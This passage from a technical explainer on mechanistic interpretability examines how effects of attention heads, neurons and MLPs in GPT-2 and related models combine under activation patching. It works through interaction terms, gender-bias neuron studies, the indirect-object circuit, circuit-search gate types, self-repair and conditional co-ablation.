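TE = Ψ(z* + δr + δ₁ + … + δ₁₂) − Ψ(z*)

Heads in the same layer don't receive input from one another, so each change appears in the sum exactly once. If Ψ is linear, the effects of the separate changes add up to the total effect, so any discrepancy must come from the curvature of Ψ. In the twelve-layer example, the last layer's effect is 2.91 and the effect of the stream entering it is 11.64, for a sum of 14.55.

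The components in such a sum must run in parallel. GPT-2 runs each layer's MLP after its heads, so the heads and the MLP need separate sums, while Pythia runs them in parallel, so they can share one. The bypass also has to cover the stream at every token position, since the sum would otherwise miss information that has already moved to another position. Each sum covers only one layer. The effects of heads in layer 5 and heads in layer 9 are shares of different totals, so adding them together brings back the double counting.

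The last possible cut is just before the final normalisation, where the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all heads and MLPs. Every component can be included in a single sum there without double counting, provided the other components' outputs stay fixed. However, a head that affects the output only through later heads gets no credit.

### Gender bias in heads and neurons

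Vig and colleagues used restoration patches to compare summed and joint effects. For attention heads on the Winobias sentences, the sum over all heads differed from the joint effect by 0.7% to 11.3%. They concluded that the heads work mostly independently and capture complementary aspects of the bias.

Other results from the same experiments suggest that some effects also cancel. When they patched heads in groups, adding at each step the head that raised the joint effect most, ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads were enough to match the effect of patching all of them. Most of the other heads contributed little, and many reduced the effect. Without the heads that reduced it, the sum of the individual effects would therefore have exceeded the joint effect instead of roughly matching it. This evidence is also limited because, as noted earlier, the patches replaced only attention weights and the effects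 were small.

The result for neurons was very different. In this experiment, Vig and colleagues used the prompts about professions, such as "The nurse said that". They defined a neuron as one coordinate of the vector at the profession word, in any layer, including the original token vector. Patching all the neurons at once necessarily gives the total effect, because replacing the token vector of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as changing the word. The effects are again proportional changes in a ratio of probabilities.

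| Model | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Joint ÷ sum | ln(1 + joint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 distil | 6.8 | 130.9 | 19 | 4.9 |
| GPT-2 small | 4.0 | 112.3 | 28 | 4.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 3.5 | 116.0 | 33 | 4.8 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.1 | 96.9 | 46 | 4.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.9 | 225.2 | 78 | 5.4 |

Vig and colleagues inferred that neurons combine synergistically. The sum of the individual effects falls short of the joint effect by a factor of 19 to 78, even though it counts some effects more than once, which should make it too large. This double counting occurs because the neurons come from successive layers of one stream, and a given coordinate sometimes had a similar effect in several consecutive layers.

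### Synergy produced by the output scale

Most of that gap could come from the choice of measure. Suppose 100 neurons are independent on the logit scale, and each adds 0.0473 to the logit difference between "he" and "she". Together they add 4.73, which multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by e^4.73, or about 113. Vig and colleagues' measure subtracts 1 from this factor, giving a joint effect of 112, as in GPT-2 small. Each neuron alone multiplies the ratio by 1.0484, an effect of 0.0484, so the single effects sum to only 4.8.

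The restoration effects thus sum to 4.8 against a joint effect of 112, close to the measured 4.0 against 112.3, in a system whose neurons do not interact on the logit scale. Removal effects for the same 100 neurons would instead sum to more than the joint effect. Near the top of the scale, where the ratio is 113 times its original value, removing one neuron lowers it by 4.6%, or 5.2 times the original ratio, and 100 such effects sum to 523.

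| Output measure | Sum of restoration effects | Sum of removal effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4.73 | 4.73 | 4.73 |
| Proportional change in the ratio | 4.8 | 523 | 112 |
| Probability of "he" | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.82 |

The last row counts only the two pronouns and starts from a logit difference of −2.0, as in the nurse prompt. The same neurons are independent by the first measure, look like a conjunction by the second, and resemble the two-out-of-three case by the third, where both sums fall short. Probability changes slowly near 0 and 1 and quickly in between, so patches that start from either end miss the steep middle.

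The size of the effect and how finely the network divides it determine how much the ratio scale distorts a sum. One neuron carrying all of the 4.73 would have an effect of 112. If two neurons shared it equally, their effects would sum to 19, and with ten neurons the sum would be 6.0. For the small effects on Winobias, even an extremely fine division could make the sum over heads in GPT-2 small only about a tenth too low. The heads could therefore look additive and the neurons synergistic on this scale even if the heads and neurons were equally independent.

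The scale may not explain everything. Since e^x − 1 is never smaller than x, if the neurons were additive on the logit scale, the ratio effects of the token vector's coordinates alone would sum to at least the average change in logit difference. The neurons of later layers would normally increase that sum. In GPT-2 large, the ratio effects sum to 2.1 over all the layers, so under additivity the average change in logit difference could be at most about 2.1, which corresponds to multiplying the ratio by 8. The average factor was about 98.

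A few prompts with very large effects can pull an average that far above the typical value, and Vig and colleagues report high variance between examples. In GPT-2 small, the mean effect was 129 for stereotypically female professions and 15 for stereotypically male ones. It is unclear whether the variance explains the whole discrepancy, so some real synergy among the neurons remains possible, especially in the larger models.

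Recomputing the sums as logit differences would settle the matter. Vig and colleagues repeated several of their analyses with three other measures: a normalised difference of the two probabilities, the total variation distance, and a measure based on the largest log-ratio of probabilities. The same heads and layers stood out, with less absolute sparsity, and they concluded that their findings were robust to the choice of measure. But they did not recompute the neuron sums, which could change even if the ranking of components did not, because all three measures stretch or compress the scale without necessarily changing the ranking.

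### Removing the indirect-object circuit

The indirect-object task uses the logit difference as its measure, so non-additivity there cannot come from the exponential scale. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 prompt pairs in which the baseline prompt had unrelated names. They removed three sets of heads from GPT-2 small: the 26 heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues identified, the other 118 heads, and all 144. To remove a head, they replaced its output at every token position with its value on the baseline prompt. The table gives the resulting drop in the logit difference.

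| | Other 118 heads intact | Other 118 heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit intact | 0 | 1.44 |
| Circuit removed | 4.75 | 3.68 |

Removing all the heads lowers the logit difference less than removing only the 26 does. This was true for 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so it is not a product of averaging. The cross-interaction between the two sets is 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44, which is −2.52 when calculated from the unrounded values. Removing the other heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 once the circuit is gone, because their remaining activity favours the wrong name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a similar finding for connections by Shi and colleagues (2024), in which knocking out the complete model did less damage than knocking out the circuit.

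The figure of 3.68 is also the total effect. The two prompts in a pair have the same template and differ only in the names, so both end in the same token at the same position. Between prompts, the vector at that token can change only through what attention heads bring in from other positions. If every head keeps its baseline output, the stream at the last token starts from the same vector as in the baseline run, gains the same head outputs and passes through the same MLPs. The result must be the baseline output. (The argument would fail if the prompts ended in different words, because the change would then reach the output without passing through any head.)

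With 3.68 as the total, the necessary share is 129% for the 26 heads in the circuit and 39% for the other 118. As with a single component and its bypass, these shares need not add up to 100%. The 129% means that removing the circuit more than undoes the effect of changing the prompt, taking the logit difference about 1.07 below its baseline value.

The single-head effects show the same thing in more detail. Vaidyanathan and colleagues list them for all 26 heads, and they add up as follows.

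| Sum over the 26 heads | Restoration effects | Removal effects |
|---|---|---|
| All heads | 3.51 (95% of TE) | 5.66 (154% of TE) |
| Only heads with positive effects | 6.52 (177% of TE) | 8.59 (233% of TE) |

The removal effects sum to more than the joint removal effect of 4.75, so the cross-interactions among the 26 heads total about −0.9. The restoration sum of 3.51 is within 5% of the total effect, but this does not show that the heads are independent, because the single restoration effects range from −1.6 to +2.6 and many heads have a large INT. The two sums differ by 2.15, which is the total of the heads' INTs, positive and negative together. This circuit contains redundancy, conjunction, serial dependence and cancellation, which together leave the restoration sum close to the total effect.

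The figure of 1.44 for the other heads matters because researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how much of the behaviour survives when they remove everything outside the circuit at once. A search that discards heads with small individual effects does not guarantee that removing them together has a small effect, because there can be many of them and single-head scores leave out the interactions between them.

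### Sums below the joint effect

Redundancy produces the opposite error, in which removing components one at a time makes a set seem less important than it is. Gong and colleagues measured this in the same circuit by setting heads to zero, from a baseline logit difference of 2.57. They separated three name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output, from eight documented backups.

| Heads set to zero | Sum of single drops | Joint drop |
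|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the sum of the individual drops roughly matches the joint drop, so checking the groups separately would not reveal the redundancy between them. The cross-interaction between the groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72, more than half of the joint drop for both groups together. A random set of the same size was approximately additive. The heads were set to zero rather than to their values on a baseline prompt, so these drops have no total effect to match, but comparing the sum with the joint drop does not require one.

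Cross-interactions between MLPs can be both positive and negative in a single circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the first four MLPs of GPT-2 small (MLPs 0 to 3) on the Greater-Than task, where the model completes the year a war ended. Hanna and colleagues had earlier described these MLPs as a chain in which each depends on the ones before it, except that MLP 2 does not depend on MLP 1. A pure chain would give only negative cross-interactions, because removing an early MLP takes away part of the later ones' input.

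| Pair | xINT, average baseline value | xINT, value from the paired baseline prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 0 and MLP 1 | −0.29 | −0.28 |
| MLP 0 and MLP 2 | −0.39 | −0.43 |
| MLP 0 and MLP 3 | −0.36 | −0.39 |
| MLP 1 and MLP 2 | +0.22 | +0.19 |
| MLP 1 and MLP 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| MLP 2 and MLP 3 | +0.13 | +0.09 |

MLP 0 behaves as the start of a chain, but MLP 2 partly duplicates its neighbours. Removing MLP 1 alone lowers the output measure by 0.374 and removing MLP 2 alone lowers it by 0.517. Removing both lowers it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum of the separate effects. The two columns agree closely, so the result does not depend on which of the two replacement values the experimenter uses.

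The later MLP in a pair can also both process the earlier one's output and duplicate some of its function. The cross-interaction then measures only the net result of the two influences. The value near zero for MLP 1 and MLP 3 could mean that the two hardly affect each other or that two larger influences nearly cancel, and the removal effects alone are not enough to tell which.

### Gate types and the search for circuits

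Automated methods for finding circuits often rely on effects measured one at a time, so what they miss depends on whether the effects combine by conjunction, redundancy or independent addition. Chen and colleagues call these cases AND, OR and ADDER gates, and worked out the consequences for three families of search method. They studied connections into a common receiver instead of whole components. Cutting the connection from A to the receiver leaves A's influence on every other component in place, which avoids serial double counting among the connections they compared.

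They checked their reasoning on a one-layer model with two heads. Its MLP applies a threshold for the AND, saturates for the OR, and passes on the sum for the ADDER.

A search that uses removals can miss one or both heads of the OR. A method that estimates each connection's effect from slopes, with all the others intact, gives both heads an effect of zero and discards both. A greedy method permanently removes the first head because the output doesn't change, then keeps the second because removing it too would destroy the output. If it had started with the second head, it would have kept the first instead. The third family, which trains an adjustable weight on each connection while rewarding small circuits, also keeps only one head, and which one depends on the initial weights. All three families have the same problem with the AND when they use restoration patches.

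The connections a circuit needs therefore depend on its purpose. To reproduce the network's output, a circuit needs every connection in the AND and ADDER gates but only one from each OR gate. To ensure that removing the circuit destroys the behaviour, it needs every connection in the OR and ADDER gates but only one from each AND gate. Chen and colleagues recommend combining both patch directions. Removing the circuits they found this way damaged performance more than removing circuits with the same number of connections found by removals alone, and repeated searches with different random seeds gave more similar results. The combined circuits were not noticeably better at reproducing the output, which fits with that task needing only one connection per OR gate.

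They also tested the gate labels in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task by cutting either one or two connections into the same receiver, 30 times for each. For AND gates, cutting two did about as much damage as cutting one. For OR gates, cutting one did very little. For ADDER gates, cutting two did clearly more damage than cutting one. These are the expected results. The joint cuts are a partly independent check, since the labels came from comparing the two patch directions.

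The measure of damage limits how precisely the test can identify an ADDER. Chen and colleagues used the KL divergence, which compares the model's whole output distribution before and after an intervention. Gong and colleagues show that the KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in the logits. If two equal and independent connections push the logits in the same direction, intervening on both would therefore do up to four times the damage of intervening on one, rather than twice. Independent addition looks somewhat redundant on this scale, so the ADDER label may also cover mild redundancy.

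The proportions of gate types also depend on the search method. The greedy method found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. The method with trained weights found far more ADDER connections, because it scores connections one by one, and each connection in an AND or OR gate gets only a fraction of the gate's effect. These counts are weak evidence about how much of a network is additive. The gates' effects on the output are somewhat better evidence. ADDER gates had the largest effects across the tasks and methods that Chen and colleagues tried, while AND and OR gates had smaller effects, similar in size to each other.

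## Interaction among the heads that name the indirect object in GPT-2

In most networks nobody knows what the components do, so an INT of −0.4 or +1.1 is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues, however, worked out a function for each of the 26 heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit years before anyone measured their INT, so one can compare the INT values with an independent account of how the heads work together.

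### Seven groups of heads

One can complete the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" in three steps: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Seven groups of heads carry out these steps. In the table, L9H9 means head 9 of layer 9, counting both from zero, and the "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.

| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
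|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | the word after the first "John" | copy information about "John" onto that word |
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | the second "John" | attend to the first "John" and signal where it is |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | the second "John" | attend to the word after the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | the last word | attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name |
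| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | the last word | attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | the last word | attend to names and lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | the last word | contribute more to the answer when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output using path patching. An ordinary patch lets every later head respond to the changed value, but path patching holds all other heads at their unpatched outputs, so the change can reach its destination only through the residual stream and the MLPs. They found the name movers and negative name movers by patching the paths that end at the logits, and the S-inhibition heads by patching the paths into the name movers' queries. Two more steps back led them to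 the early heads.

Wang and colleagues found that the name movers give the correct name 59% of their attention on average. They also calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time for name movers, and less than 20% of the time for an average head.

Two signals inside the circuit have nearly additive effects. The S-inhibition heads send the name movers one signal about which name to avoid and another about which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences that reversed one signal or both. The logit difference was −3.16 with both signals reversed, 1.77 with only the position signal correct, −0.99 with only the name signal correct, and 3.55 with both correct. The separate gains from correcting the position signal (4.93) and the name signal (2.17) sum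 to 7.10, while correcting both gained 6.71, so the interaction is only about −0.4.

### Effects of single heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head on the 1,000 prompt pairs described in the previous section, with unrelated names in the baseline prompt. The total effect is 3.68. The ranks cover all the heads in the network, from the most positive effect (1) to the most negative (144).

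| Head | Group | NIE | INT | TIE | Rank by NIE | Rank by TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H0 | name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| L10H10 | backup | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L10H6 | backup | 0.309 | −0.132 | 0.177 | 5 | 15 |
| L10H1 | backup | 0.257 | −0.146 | 0.110 | 6 | 21 |
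| L9H7 | backup | 0.154 | 0.181 | 0.336 | 9 | 11 |
| L10H2 | backup | 0.126 | −0.074 | 0.052 | 11 | 29 |
| L9H0 | backup | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| L11H9 | backup | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.045 | 16 | 33 |
| L11H2 | backup | −0.361 | 0.002 | −0.359 | 142 | 141 |
| L11H10 | negative | −0.849 | 0.021 | −0.828 | 143 | 143 |
| L10H7 | negative | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |
| L8H10 | S-inhibition | 0.254 | 0.706 | 0.960 | 7 | 4 |
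| L7H9 | S-inhibition | 0.197 | 0.794 | 0.991 | 8 | 3 |
| L7H3 | S-inhibition | 0.127 | 0.378 | 0.505 | 10 | 6 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L3H0 | duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| L0H10 | duplicate-token | −0.012 | 0.184 | 0.172 | 129 | 16 |
| L0H1 | duplicate-token | −0.142 | 0.322 | 0.181 | 139 | 14 |
| L5H5 | induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
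| L5H9 | induction | 0.006 | 0.374 | 0.380 | 32 | 9 |
| L6H9 | induction | 0.001 | 0.442 | 0.443 | 52 | 8 |
| L5H8 | induction | 0.001 | 0.106 | 0.106 | 59 | 22 |
| L4H11 | previous-token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| L2H2 | previous-token | −0.008 | 0.067 | 0.059 | 123 | 26 |

Putting L9H9's output into the baseline run raises the logit difference by 2.575, or 70% of the total effect. Taking it out of the changed run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, or 8%. Putting L9H6's output into the baseline run has the second-largest effect in the network, yet taking it out of the changed run raises the logit difference by almost 0.5.

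By contrast, the nine early heads (duplicate-token, induction and previous-token) have restoration effects close to zero or slightly negative, and nearly all of what a removal patch measures is interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain this by the baseline prompt, which has no repeated name for these heads to detect. That works for the previous-token heads, whose information is useful only when an induction head matches a repeated name to it. It is less convincing for the duplicate-token and induction heads, because a restoration patch directly supplies the result of their detection. The baseline prompt also contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so steering the name movers from one unrelated name to another hardly changes the score of Mary relative to John.

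The S-inhibition heads depend on the names in the prompt in the same way. L8H6 is the extreme case, with the largest removal effect of any head and a restoration effect of about zero. The negative name movers lower the logit difference under both kinds of patch. L10H7 lowers it less on the changed prompt than on the baseline, so its INT is positive.

The values in the table are averages over quite different prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the restoration effect across prompt pairs is larger than the mean, so the averages describe the task as a whole better than they describe any one prompt.

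### Heads that each ranking misses

An experimenter who did not know the circuit might keep the 26 heads with the most positive scores. Ranking by removal effect would recover 19 of the circuit's heads and miss the name mover L9H6, both negative name movers and four of the backups. Ranking by restoration effect would recover only 14, missing L8H6 and all the early heads except L5H5.

Each list fills all of the other's gaps except L10H7, L11H10 and L11H2. These three heads have large negative effects, so they fall to the bottom of a ranking by signed score. They would rank second, fourth and seventh among the 144 heads by the absolute size of the restoration effect.

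Combining the lists helps only if the baseline prompt can reveal the heads' effects. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names in the baseline prompt instead of using unrelated ones, the rankings nearly agreed, but all four induction heads fell outside the top 26 in the removal ranking. With unrelated names, L5H5, one of those heads, ranks second.

### Interactions between pairs of heads

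INT measures how a head interacts with the rest of the network. To see which heads are involved, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured cross-interactions, which are how much the effect of removing one head changes when another has already been removed. The table shows the four S-inhibition heads paired with one head from each early group and with the two negative name movers.

| | L3H0 (duplicate-token) | L5H5 (induction) | L4H11 (previous-token) | L10H7 (negative) | L11H10 (negative) |
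|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L7H3 | −0.064 | −0.067 | −0.037 | +0.173 | +0.112 |
| L7H9 | −0.099 | −0.240 | −0.127 | +0.366 | +0.249 |
| L8H6 | −0.167 | −0.503 | −0.252 | +0.630 | +0.420 |
| L8H10 | −0.116 | −0.203 | −0.079 | +0.447 | +0.220 |

All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an early head have a negative cross-interaction. For example, removing L5H5 lowers the task metric by 1.08 when L8H6 is in place but by only 0.58 after L8H6 is removed. Removal effects alone are not enough to distinguish a serial chain from a conjunction, but path patching had already shown that the early heads feed the S-inhibition heads, so a chain is the natural interpretation.

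Pairwise interactions do not fully describe how these heads combine. L8H6's nine cross-interactions with the early heads sum to −1.61, larger in magnitude than its own removal effect of 1.21. If only pairs interacted, removing all nine early heads would make L8H6 harmful. Higher-order terms probably offset part of the sum, since several early heads pass on the same information about the repeated name.

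All eight cross-interactions with the negative name movers are positive. L10H7 lowers the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact network but by only 0.62 without L8H6. L11H10 lowers it by 0.83 in the intact network and 0.41 without L8H6. This is probably because L8H6 steers attention towards "Mary", and the negative heads lower the score of whichever name they attend to. A positive cross-interaction between two helpful heads indicates redundancy, but L8H6 and L10H7 have opposite effects. Removing L8H6 alone lowers the logit difference by 1.21 and removing L10H7 alone raises it by 1.25, so the two effects nearly cancel when added, but removing both heads lowers it by about 0.6.

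The backups are the group most expected to be redundant with the name movers. The next table shows the effect of removing each backup before and after Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed all three name movers, with L10H7 for comparison.

| Head | INT | TIE, name movers intact | TIE, name movers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | −0.37 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| L10H1 | −0.15 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| L10H6 | −0.13 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
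| L9H0 | −0.10 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| L10H2 | −0.07 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| L11H2 | 0.00 | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| L11H9 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| L9H7 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| L10H7 (negative) | 0.37 | −1.25 | 0.27 |

L10H2 becomes about six times as important, and L11H2 switches from hurting the answer to helping it. L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 barely change, although Wang and colleagues classed them among the four backup heads that most resemble name movers.

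### What the sign of INT identifies

The sign of INT shows whether a head raises the logit difference more on the changed prompt or on the baseline. Together, the signs of INT and the NIE sort most of the circuit into recognisable patterns. Name movers have a positive NIE and a negative INT, early heads have an NIE near zero and a positive INT, and negative name movers have a negative NIE and a positive INT. These signs do not identify the other components involved or the kind of dependence.

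In the table of backups, a negative INT does not reliably indicate redundancy with the name movers. L10H10 has the most negative INT of the eight heads but no redundancy with the name movers, while L11H2 has an INT very close to zero and responds most when the name movers are removed. A positive INT is no more specific, since L5H5 and L10H7 both have one but their cross-interactions with L8H6 have opposite signs.

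A backup head's own INT is a poor guide to its backup role because the four runs behind INT use only the head's outputs from the ordinary baseline run and the ordinary changed run. The name movers are intact in both of those runs. When an experimenter removes the name movers, a later head computes a new output from the altered residual stream, and none of the four runs includes that output. The compensation appears instead in the INT of the removed name mover, because later heads can respond during the patch that removes it.

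This explains part of L9H9's INT of −2.281, but the backups cannot explain much of it, because their individual cross-interactions with L9H9 sum to only about 0.3. L10H7 is a stronger candidate, since removing the three name movers together changes its effect by about 1.5. L10H7 lowers a name's score by attending to that name in the prompt. On the changed prompt, removing L9H9 probably weakens that suppression and recovers some of the loss. On the baseline prompt there is no "Mary" to attend to, so a restored L9H9 keeps its full effect.

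### Self-repair

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues found it while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They replaced the outputs of all three known name movers with averages over sentences containing unrelated names. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated the path patching in the damaged network and found heads that now affected the logits directly. They kept the eight that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary.

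They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it does not rely on any single one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a language model with 7 billion parameters trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. They named the effect after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. They conjecture that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would favour networks that can cope with the damage.

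The experiment used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. On each prompt, it replaced the output of a whole attention layer at the last word with its value from other prompts, then measured each later layer's direct contribution, which is what that layer's output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late MLPs, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

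McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show how a component can matter even though removing it has no effect. The output is x + f, where x is the component's value, normally equal to the input u, and f is a later component's response. If f = −x, the later component cancels the first one's contribution. If f is 0 when x equals u and is u otherwise, the later component compensates for a missing x. In both cases, setting x to zero leaves the output unchanged.

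A restoration patch distinguishes erasure from self-repair. Let u be 0 on the baseline prompt and 1 on the changed prompt. Restoring x on the baseline prompt gives an output of 0 under erasure and 1 under self-repair. The first component's INT is 0 under erasure and −1 under self-repair, where the two components form an OR.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* studied single heads instead of whole layers, and used a million tokens of ordinary training text instead of factual prompts. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair in every model family tested, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the network overcorrected,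 so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit, as removing L9H6 does in the indirect-object task.

Normalisation alone may account for 30% of the repair. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the final LayerNorm divides what remains by a smaller number. On the 2% of tokens to which one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M contributed most, the divisor shrank in 91% of cases when the head's output was replaced with its output on unrelated text, in 99% when it was replaced with its average, and in all cases when it was set to zero. Small sets of MLP neurons also contributed to the repair. They erase a head's output, so they have less to erase once the head is removed. Different neurons did this on different prompts.

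### Conditional co-ablation

In July 2026, Gong and colleagues used self-repair to search for backups. Measurements on the intact network may miss a head that matters only after others have failed. They prove this with a small example in which a backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation, gradient and single-removal effect, and differ only once the primary path is gone. Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures every candidate with a chosen primary set S in place and again with S removed.

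Let z₀ be the network's logits for the whole vocabulary, and let z with a subscript be the logits after removing the components named there. For a candidate head u, the two effects are

δz_u = z₀ − z_{u}

δz_{u|S} = z_S − z_{S ∪ {u}}

and the score is the growth in their size:

score(u) = E(δz_{u|S}) − E(δz_u)

The size E(v) of a change v in the logits is its variance over the vocabulary, weighted by the intact network's probabilities p and averaged over prompts:

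E(v) = mean of Σᵢ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)², where v̄ = Σᵢ pᵢ vᵢ

Subtracting v̄ discards any shift that all the logits share, since such a shift leaves the probabilities unchanged. As the previous section explained, the difference between the two effects is the sum of the interactions that link u to S:

δz_{u|S} − δz_u = sum of I(R ∪ {u}) over all non-empty subsets R of S

Here I is the cross-interaction computed on the whole vector of logits. With three name movers in S, the sum has seven terms: three pairs, three triples and one set of four. Two runs per candidate give the sum but not the individual terms.

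Gong and colleagues tried this on 96 indirect-object prompts, with the three name movers as S and zero as the replacement value. In the experiments reported earlier, removing the name movers and the eight backups together lowered the logit difference by 1.30, about twice the sum of their single effects. Gong and colleagues also tracked the heads' direct contributions to the logit difference, which show where the compensation comes from.

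| Direct contribution | Network intact | Name movers set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The eight named backups recover 1.11 of the lost 2.52. The other 133 heads recover another 1.17 because their combined effect changes from lowering the logit difference to raising it, so the backups account for only about half of the repair by heads. The negative name movers probably account for much of the rest. Wang and colleagues had found that these heads lowered the logit difference less after the same knockout, and that L10H7's direct effect became positive.

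Gong and colleagues report an AUC of 0.941 for the score, meaning that a randomly chosen documented backup outranks a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best standard attribution method for the intact network reached 0.665, and the size of the effect after removal, without the subtraction, reached 0.758. Co-activation, which ranks heads by how strongly the size of their output correlates with that of the name movers in the intact network, came close at 0.93. However, removing co-activation's top eight heads along with the name movers reproduced the effect of removing the documented backups less well than removing conditional co-ablation's top eight did. The score's high AUC also depends on removing the name movers first. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers for damage, output change and depth, the AUC fell to about 0.40.

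Because only eight of the 141 candidates were documented backups, a ranking with a high AUC can still have mistakes near the top. Four of the eight highest-scoring heads were documented backups, and the top 20 included six. The other high scorers were not necessarily errors, given how Wang and colleagues decided which heads to count as backups. To test whether the top eight took part in the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held those eight heads at their ordinary outputs, so that they could not respond. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held the eight documented backups and 0.27 when they held random heads.

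A weakness of the score is that it squares the effect and so ignores its direction. A head whose effect reverses sign without changing size scores zero, although its interaction with the primary set is twice as large as its original effect. If the logit difference were the only output, L11H2, whose effect goes from −0.36 to +0.24, would score below zero despite having the largest cross-interaction with the name movers of any backup.

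The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared the score with a direct measure of repair in twelve test cases covering four kinds of head. The rank correlation was positive in eleven but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, removing the ten highest-scoring heads along with the main induction heads did more damage than removing ten random ones. A gradient method that used only the intact network did about as well on average.

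### Two accounts of the backups

Gong and colleagues report strong interaction between the name movers and the backups in GPT-2 small, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues find almost none for the backups L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0. Both studied the same three name movers and eight backups, so the choice of heads does not explain the disagreement.

Most of it disappears when the individual results are added up. In the data of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the cross-interactions of the eight backups with the name movers sum to 1.06. L11H2 and L10H2 account for 0.86 of this, and the three unresponsive heads account for 0.01. Gong and colleagues' removal data give a cross-interaction of 0.72 between the two groups as wholes. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the group figure also includes terms with two or more backups, but both are large and positive. Gong and colleagues also plot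 interactions head by head, and the name movers and backups together form a visible block. The plot shows only magnitudes, grouped by role, and a few strong pairs could produce much of the block.

Removing the name movers cannot change the input or output of L9H0, because two of them are in its own layer and the third is in the next one. Its effect can grow only through how later layers process that output. The same is true of L9H7, whose cross-interaction is 0.03.

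The two papers also measure different outputs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the score of Mary minus the score of John, while conditional co-ablation uses the whole vocabulary. Gong and colleagues report that less than 1% of each backup's effect, by their squared measure, lies along the difference between the two names. A backup could therefore respond strongly to the loss of the name movers, for instance by raising the scores of both names relative to all other words, and still have a cross-interaction near zero on the logit difference.

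The replacement values differ too. Setting a name mover to zero removes everything it writes, including what it would write on any prompt of this form, and changes the normalisation more than substituting a value from the baseline prompt does. To check that zeroing had not created their ranking of the heads, Gong and colleagues used average or randomly drawn activations instead, which raised the AUC slightly, to between 0.96 and 0.97. Holding the normalisation fixed raised it to 0.98. These checks do not cover the joint drop of 1.30, which was measured only with zeroed heads.

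## Ways to divide the interaction among components

In the indirect-object circuit, the name mover L9H9 has an NIE of 2.575 and a TIE of only 0.294. Giving this head a single score requires deciding how to treat the interaction, which is the difference of −2.281. One can report it separately, split it by a rule, or trace it to the components that cause it. These options provide different information and require different numbers of forward runs.

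### Reporting both patches

The simplest choice is to report the NIE, the TIE and INT for every component. For the heads of GPT-2 small, this takes 290 runs per prompt pair. The researcher doesn't have to choose a convention, and a reader can compute any other two-way split from the three numbers. However, INT shows only that a head interacts with the rest of the network, not which components are involved.

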